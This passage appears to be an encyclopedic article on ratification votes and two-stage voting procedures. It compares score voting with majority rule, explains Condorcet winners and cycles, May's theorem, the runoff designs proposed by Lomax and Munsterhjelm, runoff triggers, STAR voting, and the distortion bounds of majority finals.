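# Ratification votes on aggregated collective decisions

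## How voting rules can disagree about the winner

In voting theory, a ratification vote is a second vote in which a group either confirms the option that an earlier count selected or replaces it with another. The earlier count uses an aggregation rule, a fixed method for turning many people's votes or ratings into one collective result, such as counting first choices or adding up ratings. Different rules can select different winners from the same ballots, even when the ballots are counted correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives many examples. A ratification vote is one way to settle such a disagreement.

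### Fifty-one voters against forty-nine

Under score voting, called range voting in older posts, each voter rates every option on a fixed scale. The option with the highest total, and therefore the highest average, wins. A pairwise majority vote uses less information because it counts how many voters place each of two options above the other and ignores the size of the difference.

The *Score voting* entry in Electowiki, a wiki on voting methods, gives an example in which pairwise majority and score voting choose different winners. One hundred voters rate options A and B from 0 to 100. Fifty-one of them give A 100 and B 90, and the other 49 give A 0 and B 100. A wins by pairwise majority, 51 to 49. B wins under score voting with 9,490 points (4,590 from the first group and 4,900 from the second), an average of 94.9, while A receives 5,100 points, an average of 51.

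Supporters of majority rule hold that A should win. Foley and Maskin (2025), a legal scholar and an economist, start from the principle that the choice of a majority should prevail, which they call the majority will principle. Darlington (2017), in *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential*, argues from the equality of votes. Under majority rule, a voter who loves A and loathes B helps A as much as a voter who slightly prefers A. Most alternatives have to give the first voter more weight. Darlington gives an extreme example in which 99 voters rate A and B on a scale from 0 to 99. Ninety-eight of them rate A one point above B, the last one rates A 0 and B 99, and B wins by one point.

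Adding one person's 90 to another person's 100 and treating the sum as a total of benefit also assumes that a point stands for the same amount of benefit to both people. The ballots can't confirm this, because a voter who gives A a 0 may hate it or may simply give 0 to whichever option comes second. Counting a majority doesn't require comparing benefits between people.

The utilitarian case for B rests on the sum of everyone's gains and losses. If the ratings are honest and comparable, a win for A gives 51 people 10 points each, 510 in all, and costs 49 people 100 points each, 4,900 in all. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, states the contrast in general form. Let u(A) and u(B) be a person's utility from each option. Majority voting selects B when more than half the population has u(B) > u(A). Utilitarian choice selects B when the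 average of u(B) exceeds the average of u(A). The majority result therefore depends on the median of the differences u(B) − u(A), and the utilitarian result depends on their mean. In the example the median is −10 and the mean is +43.9, so the two results conflict.

Scholars disagree about how often that happens. Manski cites the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who called agreement between the two "a mild assumption". He also cites the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who thought that turnout makes the result reflect how strongly people feel, because those with little at stake are less likely to vote. The example partly supports Ely, since B wins the majority vote 49 to 48 if three of the 51 lukewarm supporters of A stay at home.

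Manski imagines a planner who knows the average welfare under the existing policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who vote for a proposed replacement. The planner can calculate a range for the proposal's welfare, but the range always includes the welfare of the existing policy, so the vote cannot show which of the two is better. A planner who wants to keep the worst possible regret small should adopt the proposal only if its vote share exceeds the existing welfare level. In the 51/49 electorate with A in force, this rule keeps A because B's vote share of 0.49 is below A's welfare of 0.51, even though B would raise welfare to 0.949.

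Ratings do contain it, as long as voters report them honestly. In the Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule*, defenders of score voting point out that a majority can always get its way by giving points only to its favourite. In the example, the 51 voters would have to cut their rating of B from 90 to 3 or lower. The defenders reason that if these voters do not bother, they must be nearly indifferent and so lose little.

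Darlington doubts that such restraint would last. He simulated a two-candidate contest in which 59 of 99 voters preferred A, and found that five exaggerated ballots were enough to make B win under score voting. He expects that once voters see the majority's choice lose, they will suspect the other side of exaggerating and do the same, until everyone gives one candidate the top score and the other the bottom score. Score voting between two candidates then gives the same result as majority voting. Electowiki, which takes the opposite side in the debate, makes the same prediction about two-candidate contests and considers it practically impossible for the majority's choice to lose one.

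So it is hard to see why the 51 voters would rate B at 90 if A and B were the only options. They would have good reason to if the ballot also included a third option they liked far less, and this is when the conflict between the rules matters in practice.

### Three or more options

With more than two options, "the majority's choice" needs a more careful definition. A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is an option that a majority prefers to each other option taken one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small electorate in which five voters grade three options from 0 to 4:

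| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A has the highest average grade, 2.6, so it wins under score voting. B has the highest median grade, 3, so it wins under a rule that compares medians. C is the Condorcet winner because voters 3, 4 and 5 grade it above both A and B.

A Condorcet winner need not exist at all. Three voters are enough to show it:

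| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a circle, which voting theorists call a majority cycle. Whichever option the group picks, there is another option that two of the three voters prefer.

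Condorcet cycles seem to be rare in political elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, converting respondents' ratings of parties or candidates on an 11-point scale into rankings. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Foley and Maskin report a similar result from actual ballots. Of 185 ranked-choice elections in the United States in which no candidate had a majority of first choices, all but two had a Condorcet winner.

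The usual explanation is that political preferences line up from left to right. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, a Condorcet winner always exists and is the median voter's favourite. When people judge options on several dimensions, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only if there is a much stronger symmetry among voters, which Barbaro and Kurella consider highly unlikely in large elections.

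The reassuring figures do not necessarily apply to every group that votes. Barbaro and Kurella note that in simulation studies, cycles become more likely as the number of options grows and as preferences become more random. The two American exceptions that Foley and Maskin report were elections for a city council seat in Minneapolis and a school director's post in Oakland, and party loyalties tend to be weaker in such local contests. A group can also lack a Condorcet winner without any cycle if its two leading options tie, which creates much the same difficulty for anyone who has to name a winner. The choice of rule matters most when there is no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) attributes the frequent agreement between voting rules to most elections having a Condorcet winner, which the rules tend to select. In elections without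 a clear one, agreement between pairs of rules fell by 27 to 48 percentage points.

### Why two options are easier

All of these counts treat each ballot as the voter's true opinion. A voter votes sincerely when the ballot shows what they think of the options, and strategically when they choose the ballot they expect to bring the best result, given how others are likely to vote. In the five-voter table, voter 3 likes C best, with a true grade of 3, and gives A a 2. A wins under score voting. If voter 3 raises C to 4 and lowers A to 1, A's average drops to 2.4, C's rises to 2.6, and C wins.

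Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under natural assumptions, no voting method for three or more options, including score voting, can guarantee that voters will never gain by misreporting their preferences.

With two options and a plain majority vote, voters have no incentive to misstate their preference. If the other votes favour one option by two or more, a voter who prefers A cannot change the winner. If the other votes are level or one apart, this voter's ballot can make or break a tie, and a vote for A can only move the result towards A. Voting sincerely is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, so the voter doesn't need to predict their behaviour. This holds when voters only mark which option they prefer. If they rate the two options instead, they again have an incentive to exaggerate.

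Majority voting between two options also has a theorem in its favour. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The rule must always return a result, which may be a tie. Beyond that, Holliday and Pacuit (2023), in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, set out three requirements:

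- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter cast which ballot.
- Neutrality: it makes no difference which option carries which name.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a voter switches to it, it becomes the sole winner.

To prove this, suppose that 51 voters prefer A, 49 prefer B, and some rule meeting the three requirements still lets B win. By anonymity and neutrality, the rule must then let A win whenever 49 voters prefer A and 51 prefer B. Now let two of the 51 voters switch from A to B. B was already winning and has gained support, so by positive responsiveness B must be the sole winner. But 49 voters now prefer A and 51 prefer B, so A must also win, which is a contradiction. No such rule can therefore exist. The same reasoning works for any majority, and when the two sides are equal, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

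May's theorem applies to ballots that record only which option a voter prefers, or that the voter has no preference, so it does not settle the dispute over the 51/49 electorate. Darlington notes that the theorem does not cover rules based on ratings. Score voting, which is one such rule, also treats voters alike and options alike, and a higher rating never harms an option. It can elect B because its ballots also record how strongly voters favor each option. A utilitarian can therefore accept the theorem and still object that the ballots it covers omit this information.

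Ending a voting procedure with a choice between two options avoids several difficulties. Cycles can't occur, because they need at least three options. Sincere voting is safe, and on a simple preference ballot, majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions. These advantages don't extend to how the two options were chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three voters with the rankings B-D-C-A, A-B-D-C and C-A-B-D. Suppose a chairman puts A against B, then the winner against C, and then that winner against D. If everyone votes sincerely, each vote is decided two to one and D wins, even though all three voters prefer B to D.

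## The two-stage procedure and what triggers it

A procedure with a ratification vote has four parts:

- First-stage rule: the aggregation rule that turns the first ballots into an aggregated winner.
- Challenger: the option that stands against the aggregated winner in the second vote. It can be the Condorcet winner, the runner-up or the arrangement already in force.
- Trigger: the condition under which the group holds a second vote at all.
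- Question: what the second ballot asks. Usually voters choose between two named options, and sometimes they answer yes or no to one.

In the 51/49 electorate, 51 voters rate A 100 and B 90, and 49 rate A 0 and B 100. Suppose the group uses score voting, names the Condorcet winner as the challenger, and votes again whenever the challenger differs from the score winner. Here B is the score winner and A is the Condorcet winner, so everyone votes again, this time between A and B.

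The group has to settle all four parts before the first ballot. A chairman who could pick the challenger after seeing the count would have much the same power as one who chooses the order in which options are put against each other.

### Lomax's four cases

Contributors to the Election-Methods mailing list, a forum on voting rules, worked out a procedure of this kind in December 2008. On 25 December, Kristofer Munsterhjelm suggested an idea for a runoff, a further round of voting held when the first does not settle the matter. He asked another contributor, Abd ul-Rahman Lomax, whether it could work or was too complex. Lomax liked the idea and replied with a set of conditions for holding a runoff.

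Lomax thought American reformers had expected too much of a single ballot. Some cities had adopted Bucklin voting, in which officials count first choices and then add second and third choices until a candidate has a majority. According to Lomax, such methods generally failed to produce a majority, and an actual second round of voting came to seem the more advanced reform.

He therefore wanted the first ballot to show whether a majority accepts the winner. On a ranked ballot, voters could rank a dummy candidate called "Approved", and every candidate above it would count as approved. On a score ballot, he counted any rating at or above the middle of the scale as approval. Approvals only help determine whether there is a second vote, and do not change anyone's total.

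His other condition was whether the score winner is also the Condorcet winner. Together the two conditions gave four cases:

| Who has majority approval? | Score winner and Condorcet winner | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Same option | Runoff between the two options with the highest totals |
| Neither | Different options | Runoff between the score winner and the Condorcet winner |
| Both | Different options | Runoff between the score winner and the Condorcet winner |
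| Only one of them | Different options | Undecided: the same runoff, or an outright win for the approved option |

Lomax guessed that the case in the top row would be the most common. He did not list the remaining combination, in which a majority approves an option that wins both counts, but that option presumably wins outright.

When a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner to act as challenger, Lomax would take the option with the highest total score from the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. If the score winner belongs to the Smith set, it is also the challenger, so the cycle alone does not lead to a second vote.

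### Munsterhjelm's simpler version

Munsterhjelm replied on 28 December, asking what "approved" means on a sincere ballot, since the ballot doesn't define it. Lomax answered that approving an option means deciding that one would rather see it win than face the trouble and risk of another round. A rating at the midpoint is only a rough sign of this. A voter may give an option 60 out of 100 and still want another round if it might produce something better.

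Munsterhjelm preferred to drop the majority test and always hold a second vote between the Condorcet winner and the score winner. If the same option is both, it faces the second-placed option, though he was unsure whether scores or pairwise results should determine second place. If there is no Condorcet winner, a tie-breaking rule picks one, or the group uses the scores instead. This avoids having to define approval or argue about whether a condition holds, but the group has to hold a second vote every time.

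The midpoint of the scale is 50, so on the 51/49 ballots all 100 voters approve B and 51 approve A. Both options have majority approval and the two counts have different winners, so Lomax's and Munsterhjelm's designs both call for a runoff between A and B. If everyone votes and nobody changes their mind, A wins 51 to 49. Lomax expected the score winner, here B, to do better in practice, because lukewarm supporters of the other option may stay at home or change sides.

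A small change to the ballots shows how the two designs differ. Suppose two of the 51 now slightly prefer B, rating it 100 and A 90. B then beats A by 51 to 49, still has the higher total, and has everyone's approval. Lomax's procedure ends there. Munsterhjelm's holds a second vote between B and A, although the ballots already show that a majority prefers B.

Suppose instead that two of the 51 dislike both options, and rate A 45 and B 40. A still beats B by 51 to 49, and B still wins on points, 9,390 to 4,990. But 98 voters approve B and only 49 approve A, and Lomax left this case open. If he let the approved option win without a second vote, B would win although 51 voters prefer A. A group that wants the second vote to settle disagreements between the two counts should hold it here too.

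Munsterhjelm described another version on the list in 2010, this time with a trigger. Two Condorcet methods, which always elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, each choose a finalist. One method should resist strategic voting, and the other should give better results when voters are honest. If both choose the same option, it wins outright, so a second vote can be needed only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the 51/49 electorate A would win at once, whereas Munsterhjelm's 2008 design would make A face B.

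Chris Benham, another contributor, objected that a runoff between the winners of two methods leaves the first stage open to manipulation. He proposed sending every member of the Smith set to a second round, in which voters mark all the options they approve. Under a 2013 proposal on the list, the most approved option wins if more than half the ballots approve it. Otherwise, it faces a runoff against the option with the most approvals among voters who did not approve it.

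### Triggers in public elections

Governments that hold runoffs usually use simpler ballots, on which voters mark one candidate. *A taxonomy of runoff methods* (Grofman, 2008) classifies these systems by five features: the maximum number of rounds, how many candidates advance, what share of the vote ends the contest, whether the rules change between rounds, and whether a candidate also needs support across regions.

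The share that ends the contest is the usual trigger. Most runoff systems, Grofman believes, require a majority. Costa Rica requires 40% in presidential elections. The political scientists Matthew Shugart and Rein Taagepera proposed a trigger that also depends on the runner-up, called the double complement rule. It compares how far the two leading candidates fall short of 50%. The leader wins outright if the runner-up's shortfall is at least twice the leader's. With v1 and v2 as the two percentages, there is a runoff when

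2(50 − v1) > 50 − v2.

Grofman prints the inequality with its signs reversed, but his worked example fits this version. A leader with 40% wins if the runner-up has 29%, and faces a runoff if the runner-up has 31%.

Lomax reasoned similarly later in the 2008 exchange. He saw no real need for a runoff if A has 49%, B 26% and C 25% after voters have had the chance to add lower choices. The double complement rule would also skip the runoff, because B is 24 points short of half and A only one. A plain majority trigger would require it. Lomax would skip a second round only where the ballots give a solid prediction that the leader would win it.

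These triggers all depend on how much support the leader has, as does Lomax's majority test. His test for disagreement between two counts has no direct counterpart in Grofman's taxonomy. If voters mark only their favourite, officials cannot work out which option would win each pairwise contest.

The closest parallel is Indonesia's regional requirement for presidential candidates. Under rules first used in 2004, a candidate needed more than half the national vote and at least 20% of the vote in half of the provinces to avoid a runoff. A candidate could therefore win a national majority and still face a runoff. The runoff had no regional requirement, so whichever of the two leading candidates won more votes nationally became president.

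Grofman also points out that the electorate can change between rounds. If no candidate wins a majority in the US Electoral College, the choice passes to Congress. Anyone designing a ratification vote has to decide who takes part, because a vote by a different group cannot confirm that the original voters accept the result.

### Top-two runoffs, STAR voting and vetoes

Several better-known procedures also end with a choice between two options, or let someone block a result. Adding a third option, C, to the 51/49 electorate lets us compare them. Every voter rates C one point below B, so C comes second on points, 100 behind B and well ahead of A. A remains the Condorcet winner, since 51 voters prefer it to both B and C.

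| Procedure | Finalists | New vote? | Winner if nobody changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | None | No | B |
| Ordinary top-two runoff | None needed: A has 51 first choices | No | A |
| STAR voting | B and C | No | B |
| Lomax's design, and Munsterhjelm's of 2008 | B and A | Yes | A |

In a top-two runoff, such as a French presidential election, the two candidates with the most first-choice votes advance to a second round if nobody has a majority. A compromise candidate whom most voters rank second can be eliminated in the first round, even if that candidate would beat each of the others head to head. Naming the Condorcet winner as challenger guarantees such a candidate a place in the second round.

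In STAR voting, short for "Score Then Automatic Runoff", voters rate each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two candidates with the highest total scores become the finalists. Each ballot then counts as one vote for whichever finalist it rates higher, without a second round of voting. If the example keeps its 0 to 100 scale, the finalists are B and C, and B beats C by 100 to 0. A doesn't reach the runoff because C, a near copy of B, takes second place.

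Mark Frohnmayer proposed STAR in 2014 to reduce the incentive to exaggerate under score voting. The Independent Party of Oregon used it in its 2020 primary. Voters rejected it in Lane County, Oregon, in 2018 and in the Oregon city of Oakridge in 2024.

Automatic comparisons are much older than STAR. Queensland used one, the contingent vote, from 1892 to 1942. Officials counted each voter's single ranked ballot as if there had been two rounds. Grofman argues that every runoff with single-mark ballots has a ranked counterpart that gives the same result if voters are sincere. But a ratification vote differs from an automatic comparison between the same two finalists because voters know how the first round went and may have learned something new since.

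A yes/no vote on a proposal has the same form as a ratification vote, with the status quo as the challenger. It is a ratification vote if an earlier count selected the proposal. In an ordinary referendum, a government, a committee or a group of petitioners wrote the proposal, and the ballot leaves out every other alternative. Suppose all 100 voters prefer B to the status quo, but 51 of them prefer A to B. If the ballot offers only B, it passes unanimously, and those 51 voters cannot express their preference for A.

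Accurate Democracy, a website that campaigns for Condorcet voting, objects to this practice in committees, where members often have to accept or reject a finished bundle. Its model ballot asks members to rank eight options together, including the original bill, three amended versions, postponement and "No Change". Because the status quo competes in the first count, there is less need for a second vote between it and the winner.

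A veto lets a particular person or body block a decision, however many people support it, but does not by itself choose a replacement. In a ratification vote, each voter has one vote, and the aggregated winner loses only if the challenger gets more votes. If each of the 100 voters had a veto instead, any one of the 49 who rate A at 0 could block A.

### How often the second vote would take place

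How often a second vote is needed depends heavily on the trigger. Munsterhjelm's 2008 design always requires one. His 2010 version requires one only if there is no Condorcet winner and the two methods then choose different options, so the share of elections that need a second vote can be no higher than the share without a Condorcet winner.

In public elections that limit is very low. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections (99.63%) and all but 14 of 1,070 Scottish ones (98.69%). It found one in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a website where anyone can set up a ranked poll. Some of the remaining polls may have had a tie rather than a cycle, because ties are more likely when few people vote.

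Other collections of rankings fall between these figures. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, whose data include sports results as well as votes, 86% of elections had an outright Condorcet winner, an option that beat every other. In another 8%, an option tied with at least one other but lost to none. Among rankings of cities, only 37% had an outright Condorcet winner.

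Policy proposals, which are closer to what many groups vote on, produced a Condorcet winner more often in a Finnish experiment. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (2014) reports one for 38 of its 41 topics. This is encouraging, but 41 topics are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Lomax's test can trigger a second vote even when a Condorcet winner exists, because the score winner may be a different option. Estimating how often this happens requires applying both counts to the same ratings. Hansen did this in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, using Yahoo! users' ratings of musical artists on a scale from 0 to 100. From the 500 artists with the most ratings, he took every set of seven that at least 60,000 users had rated in full and treated each set as an election.

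This gave Hansen 61,566 elections, of which only 70 had no Condorcet winner. Score voting chose someone other than the Condorcet winner in 22.6% of the rest, or about 13,900 elections. When he kept only the elections with at least 70,000 or 80,000 voters, the two winners differed in about 19%.

On these figures, Lomax's disagreement test would trigger a second vote in roughly one election in five, if the group also votes again in the case he left open. His majority test would also trigger one whenever the same option wins both counts without majority approval.

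Hansen's figures are a rough guide at best. The same artists appear in many of the elections, so the 61,566 results are far from independent. Yahoo! users also had a reason to rate honestly, since accurate ratings brought them better recommendations. Voters in a contested election may instead exaggerate, which changes the totals and how often the two winners differ.

How people fill in a rating scale can also affect the result. In the Finnish experiment, participants who had just given an idea one star gave the next idea one star 41% of the time and five stars 16% of the time. Those who had just given five stars gave the next idea one star 22% of the time and five stars 39% of the time. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* attributes this to the influence of the earlier rating, though some participants may have been harsher than others throughout. If the order of the ideas does affect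 ratings, it could make the two counts disagree for reasons that have little to do with what people want.

Ballots from political elections would be a better test. During the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022, an online experiment called *Voter Autrement* asked participants to judge the real candidates under several voting methods. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) reweights these votes to correct for who chose to respond, then uses them to arrange the candidates along a political line. It compares the resulting orderings but does not examine whether different rules elect different winners.

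A trigger that rarely leads to a second vote may still be worth having. Munsterhjelm worried in 2010 that if his two methods nearly always agreed, voters would think the runoff unnecessary. Benham replied that the methods might agree because the threat of a runoff discourages organised groups from voting strategically in the first round, and that abolishing the runoff would remove that threat.

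## What the final vote guarantees

When a group holds a second vote between two options, the form of the vote guarantees some facts about how many voters prefer one option to another, whichever rule chose the finalists. The final ballots don't record how strongly voters feel, so the winner can have a much lower average rating than the option it defeats.

### Majorities and head-to-head contests

The winner has a majority of the valid votes in the last round, because with two options and no tie, one of them must have more than half. The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, calls a two-candidate runoff truly majoritarian for this reason. In French parliamentary elections, by contrast, more than two candidates can enter the second round, and the one with the most votes wins even without a majority.

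The final guarantees the winner a majority of the people who vote in it, who may not be the people who chose the finalists. In the 2021 election for mayor of St. Louis, 44,571 voters marked the candidates they approved of, and 58,237 voters then chose between the two most approved, according to Ebadian, Latifian and Shah in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*.

A majority in the final also doesn't show that a majority prefers the winner to the options left out. In the three-voter cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each option can win a final with two-thirds of the vote if it faces the option it beats, even though two-thirds of the voters prefer the option left out.

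If everyone votes and nobody's preference changes, a Condorcet winner that reaches the final wins it. By definition, a majority prefers a Condorcet winner in a head-to-head comparison with any other option, including the other finalist.

Lomax's and Munsterhjelm's 2008 designs both put the Condorcet winner, if there is one, in every final. If turnout and preferences don't change, the Condorcet winner will beat any other option that won on points, so both designs elect it, provided that Lomax's group also votes again in the case he left open. The points can then affect the result only when no Condorcet winner exists.

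The last guarantee, which holds for any pair of finalists, is that a Condorcet loser can't win a majority final. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to every other option head-to-head, so whichever finalist it faces will beat it. A single count of first choices doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 40 voters rank C first, 35 rank A first and 25 rank B first, and all 60 supporters of A and B rank C last. C has the most first choices, but it loses to A by 60 to 40 in a runoff, and would lose to B by the same margin.

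### The cost in average ratings

To see how much a majority choice can cost, suppose voters rate two options from 0 to 1. A share p of them, more than half, prefers A to B. Let G be the average amount by which these voters rate A above B, and L the average amount by which the others rate B above A. Then

average of B − average of A = (1 − p)L − pG.

G is positive and L is at most 1, so the difference is less than 1 − p, which is less than one half. A majority choice can therefore lower the average rating by almost one half, but no more. The loss comes close to this limit when the vote is nearly tied, the majority is almost indifferent, and everyone in the minority rates B at 1 and A at 0.

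In the 51/49 electorate, p is 0.51, G is 0.10 and L is 1. The loss is 0.49 − 0.051 = 0.439, or 43.9 points out of 100. No electorate divided 51 to 49 could lose more than 49 points, so the example is close to the worst case.

The limit falls as the margin grows. The group can lose at most 40 points with a 60–40 result and at most 10 with a 90–10 result, so the vote totals also show the largest possible loss. This holds if everyone votes or the absentees are indifferent. It may not hold if people with strong views stay away, because their ratings count towards the average but the totals do not include them.

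The calculation compares only the two finalists. If the first stage eliminates an option that everyone rates at 1 and sends through two that everyone rates near 0, the loss is almost 1. Score voting in the first stage prevents this because the score winner has the highest average. If it reaches the final, the final winner's average is within one half of the best available. Lomax's procedure, Munsterhjelm's 2008 design and STAR voting all have this property, but a top-two runoff based on first choices does not.

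The winner's average rating is always less than 50 points below the loser's, but there is no limit to the ratio between their totals. Suppose 51 voters rate A 1 and B 0 on the 100-point scale, and 49 rate A 0 and B 100. A wins the final by 51 votes to 49, but B's total rating is 4,900 points and A's is 51, a ratio of about 96 to 1. If the 51 voters rate A at 0.01 instead, the ratio is about 9,600 to 1, and it grows without limit as their rating of A approaches 0.

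Researchers call this kind of worst-case ratio "distortion". Ebadian and colleagues study it under the assumption that each voter's ratings add up to 1. With two options, the ratio is then at most 3. If A wins a majority vote, at least half the voters rate it at one half or more, so A's average is at least one quarter and B's is at most three quarters.

With more options, the ratio can be larger. Suppose there are eleven options and 49 voters give their whole rating of 1 to option C. The other 51 give C nothing and divide their ratings equally among the remaining ten, at 0.1 each. C's total is 49 and every other option has 5.1. But C is a Condorcet loser, because every other option beats it by 51 to 49. No majority final can elect C, and the winner will have about a tenth of C's total. The rule that protects a group from Condorcet losers can therefore also exclude the option with by far the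 highest total. With m options, the worst ratio in elections of this kind grows roughly in proportion to m, even if the organisers know everyone's exact ratings when they choose the finalists.

The worst-case ratio can be higher still if the organisers see only which options each voter approves. Ebadian and colleagues assume that voters approve every option they rate at or above a common threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the ratio for approval voting alone grows in proportion to m. Adding a majority runoff between the two most approved options makes it grow in proportion to m².

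The extra factor comes from the second finalist. Suppose just under half of n voters give their whole rating to one option, which leads on approvals but loses the final. The other voters may have spread their approvals over all the other options, leaving the second finalist with about n/(2m) approvals. With a threshold of 1/m, each approval may reflect a rating of only 1/m. The second finalist then wins with a total rating of about n/(2m²), while the option it defeats has nearly n/2.

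Ebadian and colleagues propose a proportional runoff, in which each finalist wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This brings the worst-case ratio back to the order of m when the finalists are the two most approved options. In the 51/49 electorate, B would have a 49% chance of winning, and the expected average rating would rise from 51 to 72.5. But the group loses the guarantees of majority rule, since even a Condorcet loser can win.

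Ebadian and colleagues also ran simulations with 200 voters and between 5 and 100 options. Majority runoffs almost always did better than proportional runoffs and compared well with approval voting alone. However, these results provide little evidence about the 51/49 problem, because the simulations drew every voter's ratings from the same distribution. A minority with much more at stake than the majority would therefore have been unusual.

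Other simulations also suggest that the worst cases are uncommon. *Statistical evaluation of voting rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2016) tested 54 rules on artificial elections generated from survey data and theoretical models. Most rules did about equally well at electing the option with the highest total utility, but a few did poorly, including plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins.

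### When voters and options are points in a space

The ratio can be limited regardless of the number of options if preferences have a spatial structure. Suppose every voter and option is a point in a space, such as a line from left to right, and voters prefer whichever option is nearer. *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) defines the social cost of an option as the sum of the voters' distances from it. If a majority prefers P to Q, P's social cost is at most three times Q's.

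To prove this, let d be the distance between P and Q:

1. Voters who prefer P are at least as close to P as to Q. Voters who prefer Q are at most d farther from P than from Q, because they could reach P by way of Q. P's social cost therefore exceeds Q's by at most d for each voter who prefers Q.
2. Each voter who prefers P is at least d/2 from Q. Otherwise the voter would be less than d/2 from both options, and P and Q would be less than d apart.
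3. Q's social cost is therefore at least d/2 for each voter who prefers P. Since these voters are the majority, the excess in step 1 is at most twice Q's social cost, which makes P's cost at most three times Q's.

The limit is again lower when the margin is larger. If M voters prefer P and N prefer Q, the ratio is at most 1 + 2N/M. This limit is 2.92 for a 51–49 vote and 2 when the winner has twice as many votes as the loser.

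No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below 3 unless it leaves part of the choice to chance. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) uses an example with two voters who disagree about two options, P and Q. One voter may be at Q and the other halfway between P and Q, which makes the voters' total distance from P three times their total distance from Q. The mirror image produces the same ballots but reverses these distances. A rule that always picks the same winner from these ballots will therefore pick the option with three times the total distance in one of the two arrangements. Tossing a coin reduces the expected ratio to 2.

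The proof works for any pair of options, so a Condorcet winner's social cost is at most three times that of any other option. If there is no Condorcet winner, the group needs another rule. Copeland's rule, which elects the option with the most pairwise wins, keeps this ratio to at most 5, according to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021).

The 51/49 electorate does not fit into a space of this kind. Suppose we treat the gap between a rating and 100 as a distance. The 51 voters are then 0 from A and 10 from B, so A and B can be no more than 10 apart. The other 49 are 0 from B and 100 from A, which would put A and B 100 apart. The total distance from the voters is 4,900 for A and 510 for B, a ratio of 9.6. The bound of 3 fails because it requires the distance between two options to be the same for everybody. A group in which some members have far more at stake than others can't rely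 on it.

### How the choice of finalists matters

The spatial model also shows how far a final can correct a poor first stage. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) gives a more general result, due to Goel and colleagues. If a majority prefers P to Q, and Z is any other option, then

cost of P ≤ 2 × cost of Z + cost of Q.

The final vote gives some protection against one bad finalist, but much less against two. Suppose the first stage has eliminated Z, the best option overall. If Q costs twice as much as Z, P costs at most four times as much as Z. If Q is far worse than Z, P may be too.

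A good first-stage rule and a good final vote do not necessarily make a good procedure. *Normative properties of multi-criteria choice procedures and their superpositions* (Shvydun, 2015) examines 784 procedures that apply one of 28 rules and then a second rule to the remaining options. It reports an earlier theorem that two rules can each meet a standard condition of consistent choice while their combination violates it. Reversing the order of the rules can also change the winner.

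*Selecting the runoff pair* (Green-Armytage and Tideman, 2020) compares nine ways of choosing two finalists, including the usual plurality runoff and approval voting with a runoff. The ballots include rankings, approvals and numerical ratings. In the three-option version of the 51/49 electorate, the choice of finalists determines the result, because B wins a final against its near copy C but loses one against A.

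Near copies pose a problem for approval ballots too. Suppose 60 voters approve B and C, and 40 approve only A. B and C reach the final as the two most approved options, so the 40 approve of neither finalist, though their votes may decide which one wins. Ebadian and colleagues also tested rules that subtract points from a pair when the same voters approve both. If a pair loses one point for each voter who approves both options, B and C score 60 together, while A and B score 100. A then reaches the final, but B probably wins it, 60 to 40.

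Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, studied procedures in which majorities choose the shortlist as well as the winner. The group first puts the options in a fixed order of priority, for instance from cheapest to most expensive, or in the order members proposed them. It then takes two steps:

1. Remove every option that loses a majority comparison to an option with higher priority.
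2. From the options that remain, choose the one that beats all the others.

The second step always produces a winner if no comparisons are tied. An option that lost to a higher-priority option on the shortlist would already have been eliminated, so each option on the shortlist beats all those with higher priority. The shortlist therefore can't contain a cycle, and its lowest-priority option beats all the others. The shortlist may contain one option or several. Both steps use the same majority comparisons, so the group needs only one ballot.

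Horan and Sprumont proved that these are the only procedures that always name a single winner from the majority comparisons and meet four conditions:

- Expansion Consistency: an option that wins from each of two lists also wins from the combined list.
- Weak WARP, a weak form of an axiom about consistent choice: if A beats B in a direct comparison and also wins from a longer list containing B, then B doesn't win from any part of that list that includes A.
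- Choice IIA: majority opinions about options that are not on the list make no difference.
- Reversal Improvement: if every majority comparison went the other way, the new winner would be an option that the old winner beats in the original comparisons.

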